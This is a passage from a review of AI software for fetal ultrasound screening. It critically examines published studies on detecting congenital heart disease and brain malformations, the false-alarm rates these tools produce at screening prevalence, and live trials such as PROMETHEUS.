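Larger models allow another kind of map, which shows how much weight the model gives each image. In *Epistemic-aware Vision-Language Foundation Model for Fetal Ultrasound Interpretation*, He, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes a report from all the images of a scan. It gave more weight to abnormal images than to normal ones in 80.7% of 1,824 cases, compared with 39.1% for a general model. This shows that training shifted the model's attention towards the relevant images, but not that a clinician could use the weights to spot a wrong report. The researchers leave uncertainty estimation to future work.

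Finding out whether explanations help clinicians notice errors requires experiments with clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), nine sonographers and a trainee obstetrician estimated the stage of pregnancy from 65 images of fetal heads. They did this first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation used heatmaps and boxes to compare parts of the image with similar parts of training images.

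| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Relied on the model only when it was the more accurate | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The model's estimate clearly helped participants. Adding the explanation did not significantly improve their accuracy further or help them judge when to rely on the model, although their confidence rose slightly. Four of the ten participants did worse with the explanation. Two participants agreed with the model on every image, with and without explanations. One sonographer found that the boxes often "bore no relationship to the test image".

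Sonographers normally estimate age from measurements rather than appearance, so they had little expertise with which to challenge the model. They might be better at checking a plane, because they know which structures to expect. An explanation such as "umbilical vein not visible" may also be easier to check than a coloured patch. The 2026 review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct advice and reject wrong advice, but it also cites studies linking reassuring explanations to over-reliance.

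For plane recognition, a useful experiment would be to give sonographers some deliberately wrong labels and count how many they correct with and without the heatmap, but no such study appears to exist.

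## Going from a recognised plane to a suspected anomaly

To flag a suspected anomaly in the planes it has recognised, the software needs a diagnostic model and a rule for combining the model's results from many frames into one decision about the fetus.

### From many frames to one decision

Most systems for detecting heart disease start by selecting the frames that show the required views. They then either estimate the probability of disease in each frame or outline and measure the structures, and combine the results. In *Automated Detection of Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound Screening*, Tan, Au and colleagues (2020) found that information about the view improves the diagnosis. When they trained a network to identify the view as well as the disease, its F1 rose from 0.72 to 0.87 for healthy hearts and from 0.77 to 0.85 for hearts with CHD.

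The ensemble of Arnaout and colleagues has a separate diagnostic network for each heart view. If these networks give the *n* frames of one view disease probabilities of *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score for that view is roughly their average:

view score ≈ (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*

The software first sets low probabilities to zero in three of the views, to avoid overcounting disease. It then adds up the scores of four views and flags the fetus if the total is high enough. The total excludes the abdominal view because that view contributes little to the diagnosis. Because the software scores each view separately, 50 normal four-chamber frames cannot outweigh five abnormal outflow frames.

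Measurements can also help identify a suspected anomaly. The same ensemble outlines the heart and calculates its angle, which is normally between 25 and 65 degrees. The average in tetralogy of Fallot was 63 degrees, still within the normal range, so the angle alone would miss many cases. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Fetal and Pediatric Echocardiography* describes a model by Truong and colleagues that combines several measurements, including this angle and the size of the heart relative to the chest. In a database of 3,910 fetuses, 14.1% of whom had CHD, its sensitivity was 85% and its specificity 88%. Greyscale planes could not supply all the model's inputs, because one of the six most important was the speed of blood through the pulmonary valve, which requires Doppler.

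### How a plane error reaches the diagnosis

Suppose a fetus has transposition, which is visible in the three-vessel view but often not in the four-chamber view. The plane classifier selects ten frames as three-vessel views. If all ten are correct and the diagnostic network gives each a 90% probability of disease, the view score is 90%. If six of them show a neighbouring slice that looks normal, and the network gives each of those 10%, the score falls to 42%. If the classifier finds no three-vessel view at all, the decision depends on views in which the heart looks healthy.

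Poor frames can also cause false alarms. Arnaout and colleagues ran their diagnostic networks on frames that the plane classifier had accepted but experts had not rated as good views. Sensitivity was still 95%, but specificity was only 39%, so the software flagged about six in ten normal hearts.

Plane errors are more common in affected fetuses. In *Towards Whole-Study Screening for Congenital Heart Disease in Fetal Ultrasound*, Azzam, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to pick out heart frames using both normal and abnormal hearts, so that it would cope with unusual anatomy. It still found only 58.4% of the heart frames in fetuses with CHD, compared with 75.7% in healthy ones. A scan usually contains many frames of the heart, so a model can miss 42% of the frames without missing 42% of the affected fetuses. But if it misses the most distorted frames, the diagnostic stage loses its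 best evidence.

### The 2021 ensemble

Arnaout and colleagues published the best-known system of this kind in 2021. They trained it on up to 107,823 images from 1,326 scans, 400 of which showed one of 16 complex heart defects. The plane classifier learned only from normal hearts, while the diagnostic networks also learned from abnormal ones.

| Test scans | Number | Share with CHD | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
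| Specialist heart scans, San Francisco | 125 | 30% | 98% |
| Screening scans of the same fetuses | 125 | 30% | 93% |
| Those screening scans plus 3,983 normal ones | 4,108 | 0.9% | 99% |
| Specialist heart scans, Boston | 423 | 92% | 89% |

On the set of 4,108 scans, which had a realistic prevalence, the software achieved an impressive 95% sensitivity and 96% specificity. However, all three San Francisco sets contain the same 37 affected fetuses, so they do not give three independent estimates of sensitivity. The result also depends partly on favourable images, because the software used only frames whose view it had identified with high confidence, and experts checked its top five frames from each scan before the diagnostic stage. The test may therefore understate the harm from plane errors.

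Even so, only 20% of the alarms were correct. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged fetuses that are unaffected, was 100% after rounding, but software that never raised an alarm would have scored 99.1% on the same scans.

The researchers also compared the ensemble with seven clinicians, with both given only one image per view. The comparison used only the 38 of 125 screening scans that contained all five views. The software had a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%, compared with 86% and 68% for the clinicians. The published confidence interval for the software's sensitivity, 47% to 100%, implies that only eight of the 38 fetuses were affected.

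Results were less impressive for networks trained to detect a single defect, with a sensitivity of 71% for tetralogy of Fallot and 89% for hypoplastic left heart. The researchers compared these with reported clinical detection rates as low as 50% and 30% respectively, but the English audit found rates of 75.4% and 92.7% at the anomaly scan. The test sets differ too much for a fair comparison, but software that compares well with a weak service may add little where detection is already good.

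In a test on ten pairs of twins, the software flagged both affected fetuses and about five of the 18 healthy ones.

### The same ensemble on community scans

*Deep-learning model for prenatal congenital heart disease screening generalizes to community setting* (Athalye, van Nisselrooij and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test of the ensemble in the Netherlands, using stored screening scans of 66 fetuses with severe CHD and 42 healthy ones. The affected fetuses came from a regional registry that records defects whether or not anyone noticed them before birth, so this is one of the few tests to include a fair number of missed cases. Three fetal heart experts also judged the stored scans without knowing the diagnoses.

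| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening scan | 53% | 100% (by design) |
| Software, stored images | 91% | 78% |
| Experts, stored images | 55% | 71% |

The software flagged 27 of the 31 cases that the original sonographers had missed. It also flagged 16 of 19 cases with defect types absent from its training data. Its biggest gain over the sonographers was in coarctation, where it flagged all 11 cases and they had detected 3. It did slightly worse than they did on transposition, flagging 10 of the 12 cases when they had detected 11.

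The 27 rescued cases include all 14 in which the images were technically poor, and five of the seven in which reviewers could see no defect even when they knew the diagnosis. Athalye and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may have detected features that the experts could not see, or may respond to anything unusual. A simpler possibility is that it often flags poor images. If its false alarm rate on these images were 61%, as in the earlier test on poor frames, it would flag eight or nine of the 14 without recognising any defect. Such an alarm would not be a diagnosis, but it could still be useful if it prompted the sonographer to try again.

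The main accuracy figures also leave out two scans with too few usable images. The counts imply that one was from an affected fetus and one from a healthy fetus. Treating both as failures lowers sensitivity to 89% and specificity to 76%.

### Analysing the whole scan

Azzam and colleagues tried to reduce the dependence on standard planes. Their software first searches for frames that show the heart, whatever the view. It then uses multiple instance learning, which gives all the frames from one fetus a single label, such as "healthy" or "CHD". During training, the model learns how much weight to give each frame, so nobody has to mark which frames show the defect. The software can display the most heavily weighted frames for a clinician to check.

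On 177 test cases from its development data, the model had an AUC of 98.5%, a sensitivity of 97.2% and a specificity of 99.0%. The mix of sources gives reason to doubt this result. All but one of the 357 affected fetuses came from hospitals in Nebraska, while two-thirds of the 512 healthy ones came from public collections, mostly the Barcelona stills. A model that only recognised the public images could have correctly classified about two-thirds of the healthy test cases. The researchers removed text and measuring marks, but each source still has its own image texture. The Nebraska scans also contained far more frames than the public cases, which could have helped the model identify the source.

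The model then had an AUC of 51.3%, no better than guessing, on 790 cases from a different institution. Without the step that selects heart frames, the AUC was 18%, meaning the model usually ranked healthy fetuses as more suspicious than affected ones. Azzam and colleagues raised the AUC to 94.4% by adjusting the model so that its features varied in similar ways across the two sets of cases. The adjustment required no diagnoses from the new institution, but it used the same 790 cases the model was tested on, only 23 of which had CHD. A hospital that made the same adjustment would still need its own confirmed cases to check whether it worked.

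### Reader studies of commercial heart software

In a reader study, clinicians interpret the same stored scans with and without the software. This is closer to clinical use than testing the software alone, because the clinician can reject its alarms. The main published study of commercial heart software is *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software* (2025; in print January 2026). Seven obstetrician-gynaecologists and seven specialists in high-risk pregnancy each read 200 scans from 11 centres. Half the scans had at least one of eight findings that suggest a severe heart defect.

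| | Readers alone | With software |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 82.5% | 97.4% |
| Sensitivity | 78.2% | 93.5% |
| Specificity | 75.9% | 97.0% |
| Average reading time | 274 seconds | 226 seconds |

*AI Significantly Improves Detection of Prenatal Ultrasounds Suspicious for Major Congenital Heart Defects* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2025), a conference abstract about the study, describes how the software analyses all the greyscale video clips in an examination, reports each finding as present, absent or inconclusive, and highlights the frames where a clinician can check it. Four of the abstract's authors work for BrightHeart, which makes the software.

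The size of the improvement is persuasive, but the readers performed surprisingly poorly without software. They wrongly flagged almost a quarter of the unaffected fetuses, a rate no screening service could sustain. An earlier reader study, *AI-Enhanced Detection of Congenital Heart Disease Suspicion in Second Trimester Ultrasounds* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2024), found a specificity of only 54.6% without software and 90.7% with it. The researchers suggest that the large share of affected fetuses may explain why unaided readers performed so differently from clinicians in practice. Readers who see many abnormal hearts may become quicker to suspect another. If so, part of the gain in specificity comes from correcting false alarms caused by the study's design.

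The study also required interpretable clips of the four-chamber view and both outflow views. It therefore tested how clinicians interpreted the planes after someone had obtained them, and could not show whether software helps when a view is missing. A panel of fetal heart experts decided which findings were present, so a reader who called a scan normal would have been marked correct if a defect was not visible in the recording.

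*Artificial Intelligence for the detection of fetal ultrasound findings* (Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test of software on its own, in which the software reached a decision in 98.7% of examinations. That share depends heavily on which scans are tested. Fewer than half of the routine scans that Saphier and Saphier collected had the clips that BrightHeart's software needed.

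### Brain malformations and PAICS

Software for the brain can often work from fewer planes, because several major malformations change how a single cross-section looks. The Prenatal Ultrasound Diagnosis Artificial Intelligence Conduct System (PAICS), developed in China, sorts images and videos of the standard brain planes into nine abnormal patterns and one normal pattern, and marks the suspicious area. One abnormal pattern is a cavum septi pellucidi that cannot be seen, so a missing landmark can be flagged as a possible sign of disease, not only as a reason to reject the plane.

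Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) describe its development in *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations*. The team used 43,078 images from 13,400 normal fetuses and 2,448 with malformations. Average sensitivity across all images was 95.9% in the internal test and 81.7% on 812 images from another hospital. The paper describes splitting the images at random rather than the fetuses. If images of the same fetus entered both the training set and the internal test, that would explain part of the drop in sensitivity.

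The same paper reports a randomised trial with 36 readers from 32 hospitals. They classified 549 images and 160 videos from 558 fetuses in three ways: without PAICS, with its result on the screen from the start, and with its result shown only after they had given their own answer. Each reader used all three methods, in random order, on different sets of images.

| Average accuracy | Without PAICS | PAICS from the start | PAICS after a first answer |
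|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| Competent readers | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| Trainees | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| All readers | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| Median time per item | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |

Trainees with PAICS were slightly more accurate than experts without it. Accuracy was highest when readers saw the PAICS result after giving their own first answer, but the gain over showing it from the start was smaller than the three-point difference the researchers had decided would matter. They prefer showing it from the start, which is faster. A service might reasonably choose the slower method, since readers must commit to an answer before seeing the software's result. The averages combine answers that PAICS corrected with any that it made wrong, so they do not measure how often it misled someone.

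The trial randomised how readers worked through stored images, not which pregnant women received a scan with software. Its analysis also treats 25,524 readings as independent, although they come from 558 fetuses and 36 people, so the published margins of error are too narrow.

Only 99 of the 709 items (14%) were normal, whereas 96% of the fetuses scanned at the two hospitals during the study period were normal (19,709, against 734 with abnormal brains). Lin, Zhou and colleagues expect more false positives in live use.

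Image selection also made the task easier. Experts with more than ten years of experience had obtained every image, and the researchers excluded images with obvious shadows or poor magnification. Even so, unaided readers found the cavum pattern the hardest, with an AUC of 68%. This rose to 77% when they saw the PAICS result from the start. In a routine scan, readers would also have to decide whether the cavum was absent or the slice was wrong, a problem that the selected images largely removed.

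### False alarms at screening prevalence

CHD affects about 6 to 13 in every 1,000 fetuses, according to the review *Enhancing Fetal Anomaly Detection in Ultrasonography Images*. At the lower figure, 10,000 scans would include 60 affected hearts and 9,940 unaffected ones. For software with a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 98%:

- true alarms = 60 × 0.81 ≈ 49
- false alarms = 9,940 × 0.02 ≈ 199

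About one alarm in five would be correct. If specificity fell to 93%, the software would raise about 696 false alarms, and only one alarm in 15 would be correct. At the higher prevalence of 130 per 10,000, it would raise about 105 true alarms at either specificity, along with 197 false alarms at the higher specificity and 691 at 93%.

The table applies the published results to 10,000 scans with 60 affected hearts, on the generous assumption that the accuracy would stay the same.

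| | Affected, flagged | Affected, missed | Unaffected, flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81% sensitivity, 98% specificity | 49 | 11 | 199 | 20% |
| 81% sensitivity, 93% specificity | 49 | 11 | 696 | 7% |
| Reader study, without software | 47 | 13 | 2,396 | 2% |
| Reader study, with software | 56 | 4 | 298 | 16% |
| 2021 ensemble, Dutch scans | 55 | 5 | 2,187 | 2% |

Raising specificity by one percentage point prevents about 99 false alarms, while raising sensitivity by one point detects less than one additional affected fetus. Missing a critical defect is more serious than a false alarm, since it can lead to a baby's death, while a false alarm usually leads to another scan. But a service with too few specialists might be unable to examine 2,000 extra women, and the delay would also affect those whose babies had a defect.

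Small studies cannot estimate the number of false alarms precisely. The reader study gives a range of 94.9% to 99.1% for specificity with software, which corresponds to between 89 and 507 false alarms in 10,000 scans.

Checking for more findings increases false alarms. If software looked for eight findings, each with a specificity of 99%, and the errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 7.7% of unaffected fetuses for at least one of them. The heart reader study accounts for this by measuring accuracy for "any finding". A hospital that combined separate tools for the heart, brain, spine and abdomen would have to measure the false alarms from all of them together.

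### Why published accuracy is hard to carry over

The studies do not all look for the same disease, and the systems described above show how much the definitions vary. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities*, which covers research up to February 2025, found 15 studies. Fourteen developed and evaluated their own model, and only one tested an existing model on outside data.

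| System or test | What counts as affected | Images used for the decision | Share affected in the test | How researchers established the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 ensemble | One of 16 complex defects | Four heart views | 0.9% to 92% | Expert review, with birth records for some |
| Dutch test of the ensemble | A defect needing surgery in the first year | Four heart views | 61% | Regional registry |
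| Commercial reader study | Any of eight suspicious findings | Video including three required views | 50% | Expert panel viewing the scans |
| Nebraska whole-scan model | Critical or non-critical CHD | Any heart frames | 41%, then 2.9% | Heart scan after birth for the Nebraska cases |
| Truong's measurement model | CHD of any recorded type | Heart measurements | 14.1% | Heart scan after birth |

The 2021 ensemble's test sets excluded isolated holes between the ventricles, because these rarely need treatment around birth. The Dutch set included 11 such holes, all severe enough to need surgery in the first year. Because the two studies included different kinds of cases, an average of their sensitivities would not be accurate for either group.

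Arnaout and colleagues excluded pregnancies with maternal diabetes or lupus, and fetuses with an abnormal heart rhythm, from their normal group. They excluded fetuses with major malformations outside the heart from the whole study. These exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but a screening service has to scan all of these pregnancies. A diaphragmatic hernia, for example, can push a structurally normal heart out of place, and software trained without such cases might raise an alarm for the wrong reason or fail to find the heart views.

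Transposition occurs in 4.1 of every 10,000 births, so a study that took every woman in turn, without adding extra affected fetuses, would need nearly half a million scans to include 200 cases. Even an enriched test set contains few cases of the rarer defects. The 66 affected fetuses in the Dutch test had 19 types of defect, nine of which occurred only once. For each of those nine, the measured sensitivity could only be 0% or 100%.

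Incomplete follow-up after birth can make software look better than it is. If researchers count only the defects that clinicians noticed during pregnancy, they leave out the cases that screening missed, which are probably the hardest for software too. Arnaout and colleagues collected scans from 2000 onwards, but could check diagnoses against newborn records only for scans from 2012 onwards. Some of the older scans labelled normal may therefore show heart defects that nobody had found.

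In a hypothetical group of 60 affected fetuses, clinicians detect 40 before birth. The software flags 36 of those 40, but only 8 of the 20 that clinicians miss.

| Follow-up after birth | Known affected | Flagged by software | Apparent sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Finds five of the 20 missed cases | 45 | 38 | 84% |
| Finds all 20 | 60 | 44 | 73% |

With no follow-up, the researchers would also count the software's eight most valuable alarms, the ones for defects that clinicians had missed, as false.

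## Trialling the software with sonographers and pregnant women

Reader studies on stored images, such as that of Morisset and colleagues, leave out the scan itself. Researchers must test the software during live scans to learn whether it helps sonographers obtain the planes, how much time it saves them and whether it distracts them from the anatomy. Few trials have done this, and the most informative come from one London group.

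### The London pilot

Matthew, Skelton and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring a new paradigm for the fetal anomaly ultrasound scan*, tested live assistance on 23 women between May 2019 and March 2020. All had already had an anomaly scan that led to no referral. Two sonographers scanned each woman one after the other, one with the software and one without, and alternated between the methods.

A version of SonoNet labelled the live video, and other networks took the measurements. A green, amber or red light for each of 13 planes showed the software's confidence that it had captured the view. The sonographer could keep moving the probe instead of freezing the picture, and afterwards chose from five candidate images for each plane.

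| | Standard scan | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Average scan time | 21.9 minutes | 14.3 minutes |
| Average reporting time | 2.4 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| Brain, abdomen and femur planes saved | 90 of 92 (98%) | 74 of 80 (93%) |
| Other nine planes saved | 204 of 207 (99%) | 117 of 180 (65%) |

The software cut scanning time by about a third, but it left an average of three and a half planes per woman without a satisfactory image. Standard scans missed an average of one plane for every four or five women. The nine planes that the software often failed to save were the profile, the lips, the kidneys, two views of the spine and four of the heart. In a real clinic, the sonographer would have to go back for the missing images, which would use up some of the time saved.

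Another sonographer compared pairs of images without knowing which method had produced them. The software's images of the head and abdomen were about as good as the standard ones. For the femur, the sonographer preferred the standard image in 69% of pairs and the software's in 19%.

In the standard scans that Matthew and colleagues analysed, the sonographer had the picture frozen for 7.8 minutes on average, almost exactly the time the software saved. But in 782 recordings of routine scans, the figure was only 3.8 minutes. The pilot required three measurements of each structure on three different images, and many clinics probably take fewer. If the software mainly removes frozen time, the saving in an ordinary clinic may be closer to four minutes than eight.

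Both sonographers found it easier to concentrate on interpreting the images when using the software. They were two of the paper's three joint first authors, so a trial with outside sonographers was the obvious next step.

### How PROMETHEUS worked

Day, Matthew and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence to Assist in the Screening Fetal Anomaly Ultrasound Scan (PROMETHEUS)*, trialled the software with 78 pregnant women and 58 sonographers. In 26 of the women the fetus had congenital heart disease, and in the other 52 a specialist heart scan had shown a normal heart. Two sonographers came to the research clinic on each study day, and one was randomly chosen to use the software. Both sonographers scanned each woman, so each fetus served as its own comparison.

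The software saved images of 13 planes and took four measurements, but it did not look for anomalies. A tablet beside the ultrasound machine showed a progress bar for each plane and a running estimate of each measurement, with a margin of error. At the end, the software proposed one image per plane, which the sonographer could accept or replace with one of eight others. In the standard scan, the sonographer saved one image of each plane by hand and took every measurement three times.

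After each scan, the sonographer wrote a report and chose between routine care, a repeat scan and referral to a specialist. A scan counted as detecting CHD if the sonographer referred the woman and described at least one heart view as abnormal or not seen, so a sonographer who referred a woman after failing to find a heart view could be credited with detecting the defect.

| | Standard scan | With software | Difference |
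|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for CHD | 76.9% (20 of 26) | 80.8% (21 of 26) | 3.8 points (−18.9 to 26.6) |
| Specificity for CHD | 92.3% (48 of 52) | 100% (52 of 52) | 7.7 points (−0.6 to 16.0) |
| Sensitivity for any malformation | 81.5% (22 of 27) | 88.9% (24 of 27) | 7.4 points (−15.9 to 30.7) |
| Specificity for any malformation | 92.2% (47 of 51) | 98.0% (50 of 51) | 5.9 points (−3.8 to 15.5) |
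| Median scan time | 19.7 minutes | 11.4 minutes | 9.3 minutes on average (7.4 to 11.1) |
| Median workload score | 46.5 | 35.2 | 10.0 points on average (4.6 to 15.4) |

### What the detection rates can support

The difference in sensitivity for CHD, which was the trial's main question, comes down to one fetus. The width of the interval also shows how often the two scans disagreed. If the software-assisted scan alone found *b* of the *n* affected fetuses and the standard scan alone found *c*, then:

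difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

margin = 2.24 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

The factor 2.24 gives a 97.5% interval, which the researchers used because they were testing both sensitivity and specificity. The published figures fit only if *b* is 4 and *c* is 3.

| | Standard scan found CHD | Standard scan missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Software-assisted scan found CHD | 17 | 4 |
| Software-assisted scan missed it | 3 | 2 |

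Two sonographers working without software would also disagree about some fetuses, so a split of four to three says almost nothing about the software.

Day and colleagues conclude that the assisted scan was "non-inferior". In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest loss they will tolerate, and the intervention passes if the confidence interval excludes a loss that large. The margin here was 25 percentage points and the largest loss in the interval was 18.9, so the software passed. But a service would hardly accept a loss of 18.9 points, which would have roughly doubled the number of missed cases in the English audit.

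The researchers acknowledge that the trial could detect only large differences and that smaller but clinically relevant ones may exist, and they advise readers to interpret the results with caution. Their abstract is less careful and reports time savings "without a reduction in diagnostic performance". King's College London's press release, *AI could help sonographers identify abnormalities in unborn babies more quickly*, also describes faster scans without loss of accuracy or reliability. The trial found no reduction in sensitivity, but it was too small to rule out a serious one.

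The trial also gave little support to the original hypothesis that the software would find more anomalies. That hypothesis is in the trial's public registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help improve fetal ultrasound scanning* (2022), which does not mention non-inferiority. According to the published paper, the researchers agreed the analysis plan before they collected any data.

The primary outcome was CHD, but the sensitivities in the abstract, 88.9% and 81.5%, are for all malformations. The higher figure, for the assisted scans, probably includes some luck. Counting all malformations adds only one fetus to the affected group but three to the number that the assisted scans found. One of the three is the additional fetus, and another could be the only fetus with both CHD and a confirmed abnormality elsewhere. The third must be a fetus that the sonographer referred for another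 reason without flagging its heart defect. That reason was probably a false suspicion, because during the assisted scans sonographers suspected four abnormalities outside the heart that specialists later ruled out, and three of those fetuses happened to have CHD.

The result for specificity is a little stronger, since all four false alarms about the heart came from standard scans. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024) called the difference in specificity statistically significant in an earlier version of the paper. The published version adjusts for having two primary outcomes, and its interval for the difference just includes zero.

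### How the trial differed from routine screening

The average fetus was about 25 weeks old, some five weeks older than at a typical English anomaly scan. A larger heart is easier to examine, so both methods may do worse at 20 weeks.

Doctors had already diagnosed every heart defect, and 24 of the 26 women had come to the specialists because someone suspected CHD. The trial therefore left out the defects that screening misses, which are the ones better software would most need to find. Only ten of the fetuses had one of the four heart defects in the English audit. Eight others had a right-sided aortic arch, which often causes no symptoms. Day and colleagues reply that they could not recruit from ordinary screening because they would not have known reliably which hearts were normal. That is a good reason for the design, but we still can't compare the sensitivities with those of a national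 programme.

The sonographers were volunteers, and half were doctors. They did not know which fetuses were affected or that the trial was about the heart, but they knew an anomaly might be present. Each scanned no more than three women, so they may have been more thorough than usual. Even so, with each method they missed about one in five defects that someone else had already found.

All the scans used one model of ultrasound machine, the GE Voluson Expert 22, so the trial could not test how the software performs on other manufacturers' images. The trial also used a simplified anomaly scan, which left out the placenta, the amniotic fluid and the cervix and did not allow Doppler.

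The prototype was also unreliable. Technical failures disrupted the reporting or saving of images in one or both scans for 11 of the 78 women. When a sonographer could not complete the written report, the researchers recorded a spoken one, so all 78 women stayed in the main analysis, but only 67 stayed in the analysis of image quality.

### Time and workload

The evidence on time is much stronger than the evidence on detection. Even the low end of the interval is a saving of more than seven minutes. The assisted scans did not shift work to the reporting stage, since reports took about four minutes with either method, including the time sonographers spent reviewing the software's images on the tablet.

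The time saving is less certain outside the trial. Like the pilot, PROMETHEUS required three measurements of each structure, but Day and colleagues say that many sonographers measure only once. A sonographer who does ten scans a day would save 83 minutes, going by the difference in medians, but 38 minutes if the software saved only the time for which the image was frozen in the pilot's sample of routine scans.

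How a service uses the time saved may matter as much as the amount. Day and colleagues suggest that sonographers could talk more with parents or look longer at an area of concern. A hospital short of staff could instead book more women into each session, which would remove the spare time that sonographers need to complete difficult scans.

The workload scores come from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate six aspects of a task, such as mental demand, effort and frustration. According to Day and colleagues, a fall of about 11 points is like moving from the middle of the published scores across many fields to the 25th centile. On a second scale, which rates mental effort in nine steps, the score fell from 6 to 5. The sonographers knew which method they were using, so enthusiasm for a new tool may have lowered their ratings. But they had only 15 minutes of training,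 and the scores might fall further with practice.

The researchers had expected a lighter workload to improve detection. It may still do so, but in this trial workload fell clearly while detection differed by one fetus.

### The quality of the saved images

Fetal medicine experts later rated the saved images without knowing which method had produced them. They called an image clinically acceptable if it allowed a reasonable assessment of the relevant conditions on the English list. At first, they rated the software's images worse on every plane.

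A model for judging image quality became available after the trial had started. The researchers ran it on all the frames saved during the assisted scans, and a research sonographer picked the best of the model's top nine frames for each plane. The last column below shows the result. The heart percentages appear to come from 43 fetuses and the rest from 67.

| Plane | Standard scan | Software in the trial | Software with the later quality model |
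|---|---|---|---|
| Transventricular | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Abdomen | 91% | 75% | 81% |
| Femur | 90% | 87% | 94% |
| Lips | 88% | – | 54% |
| Transcerebellar | 81% | 61% | 81% |
| Kidneys | 81% | 51% | 57% |
| Spine, sagittal | 79% | 42% | 39% |
| Right outflow | 79% | 51% | 67% |
| Three-vessel-and-trachea | 74% | 51% | 65% |
| Profile | 70% | 64% | 72% |
| Four-chamber | 67% | 47% | 70% |
| Left outflow | 67% | 54% | 44% |
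| Spine, coronal | 55% | 15% | 57% |

The table omits one figure for the lips because the published value does not fit its own margin of error.

The live software had ranked frames by simple features, such as sharpness, zoom and how late in the scan they came. Day and colleagues conclude that for many planes it had saved good frames but not offered them to the sonographer. The results for the coronal spine support this, as the share of acceptable images rose from 15% to 57% with no new scanning. However, part of the improvement may have come from the research sonographer choosing more carefully than someone in the middle of a trial session.

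Five planes remained significantly worse than in the standard scans: the transventricular, left outflow, lips, kidneys and sagittal spine views. The other eight did not differ significantly, but there were too few fetuses to show that they were equal. The right outflow view, for example, was still 12 points worse. The researchers expect a larger set of labelled training images to help with the weak planes.

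Poor saved images did not necessarily harm detection during the trial, because the sonographers also used the live picture to make their decisions. Image quality matters more for the archive, since more than half of the four-chamber images from the live software were too poor for an expert to assess properly.

The measurements were more successful. Two estimates by the software, taken from scans by different sonographers, agreed more closely than repeated measurements by one sonographer in a single scan. But the software's measurement of head circumference differed from the manual one by 4.94 mm on average, and nobody knows which was more accurate. Day and colleagues point out that subtracting a constant would remove this average difference. A hospital would need to do this before using its existing growth charts with the software.

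### Sending heart clips to a second expert

The group also tested a different use of plane recognition on the trial recordings. Breast screening programmes often have two experts read each mammogram, but a fetal scan usually gets only one reading, partly because reviewing a whole video takes too long. *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence* describes software that selects the nine best frames of each of five heart planes and cuts a five-second clip around each frame, merging clips that overlap.

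Five fetal heart specialists reviewed material from 48 of the PROMETHEUS fetuses, half of them with CHD. For each fetus they saw the clips at one time and the still images from the standard scan at another, and answered "normal", "abnormal" or "uncertain". The researchers then counted a fetus as flagged if either the reviewer or the sonographer at the original standard scan had raised a concern.

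| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Standard scan alone | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| With review of stills, "uncertain" not referred | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| With review of clips, "uncertain" not referred | 97.5% | 76.7% |
| With review of stills, "uncertain" referred | 97.5% | 45.0% |
| With review of clips, "uncertain" referred | 99.2% | 60.0% |

The clips raised sensitivity by 18 points, but nearly a quarter of the healthy fetuses now had a false alarm. Under this rule, a second reviewer can add alarms but cannot remove them. The researchers accept that the specificity is probably too low for clinical use. They suggest training the reviewers and adding software that detects disease.

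The gain in sensitivity may also be overestimated. The stills came from the standard scan, while the clips came from the assisted scan by another sonographer, so adding the clips gave each fetus a second examination as well as a second opinion. In a real service, the reviewer would see clips from the original scan, and if the sonographer had never found the outflow tracts, the clips would not show them either. The comparison between clips and stills has the same problem, because the sonographer changed along with the format. Movement probably helps, but this comparison cannot show how much.

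Reviewing the clips took a median of 3.75 minutes, compared with 1 minute for the stills and about 20 for a whole video. In a hospital with 5,000 anomaly scans a year, reviewing the clips would take about 310 hours of specialist time. The sonographers might save more time than that, but heart specialists are much scarcer.

### Other live trials

*Study Comparing Two Image Acquisition Modalities for Second-trimester Pregnancy Screening Ultrasound (Echo-IA)* (2025) is a French trial of a commercial product, Samsung's Live View Assist, in routine screening. The software recognises the required planes, freezes them and ticks them off on a checklist. A clinic in Toulouse began recruiting 50 women in December 2025 and expected to finish in June 2026, according to the trial listing on Syfrah. No results appear to be available yet.

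Echo-IA tests whether the 20 mandatory images that the software approves are as good as those a sonographer saves by hand. It is a useful check on the weakness that PROMETHEUS exposed, and it includes women at the normal stage of pregnancy for the scan. But it counts each image as a separate observation, although one awkwardly placed fetus can spoil many images. Its sample of 50 women is also too small to measure how well anomalies are detected.

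Software can also help after the scan. In *Effectiveness and clinical impact of using deep learning for first-trimester fetal ultrasound*, doctors received automatic feedback on the quality of their first-trimester images. The proportion of standard images then rose by 7.7% among junior doctors and 5.1% among those with moderate experience. Doctors still perform the scan themselves, and this kind of feedback may improve their skill instead of replacing it.

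### The FRAIYA trial

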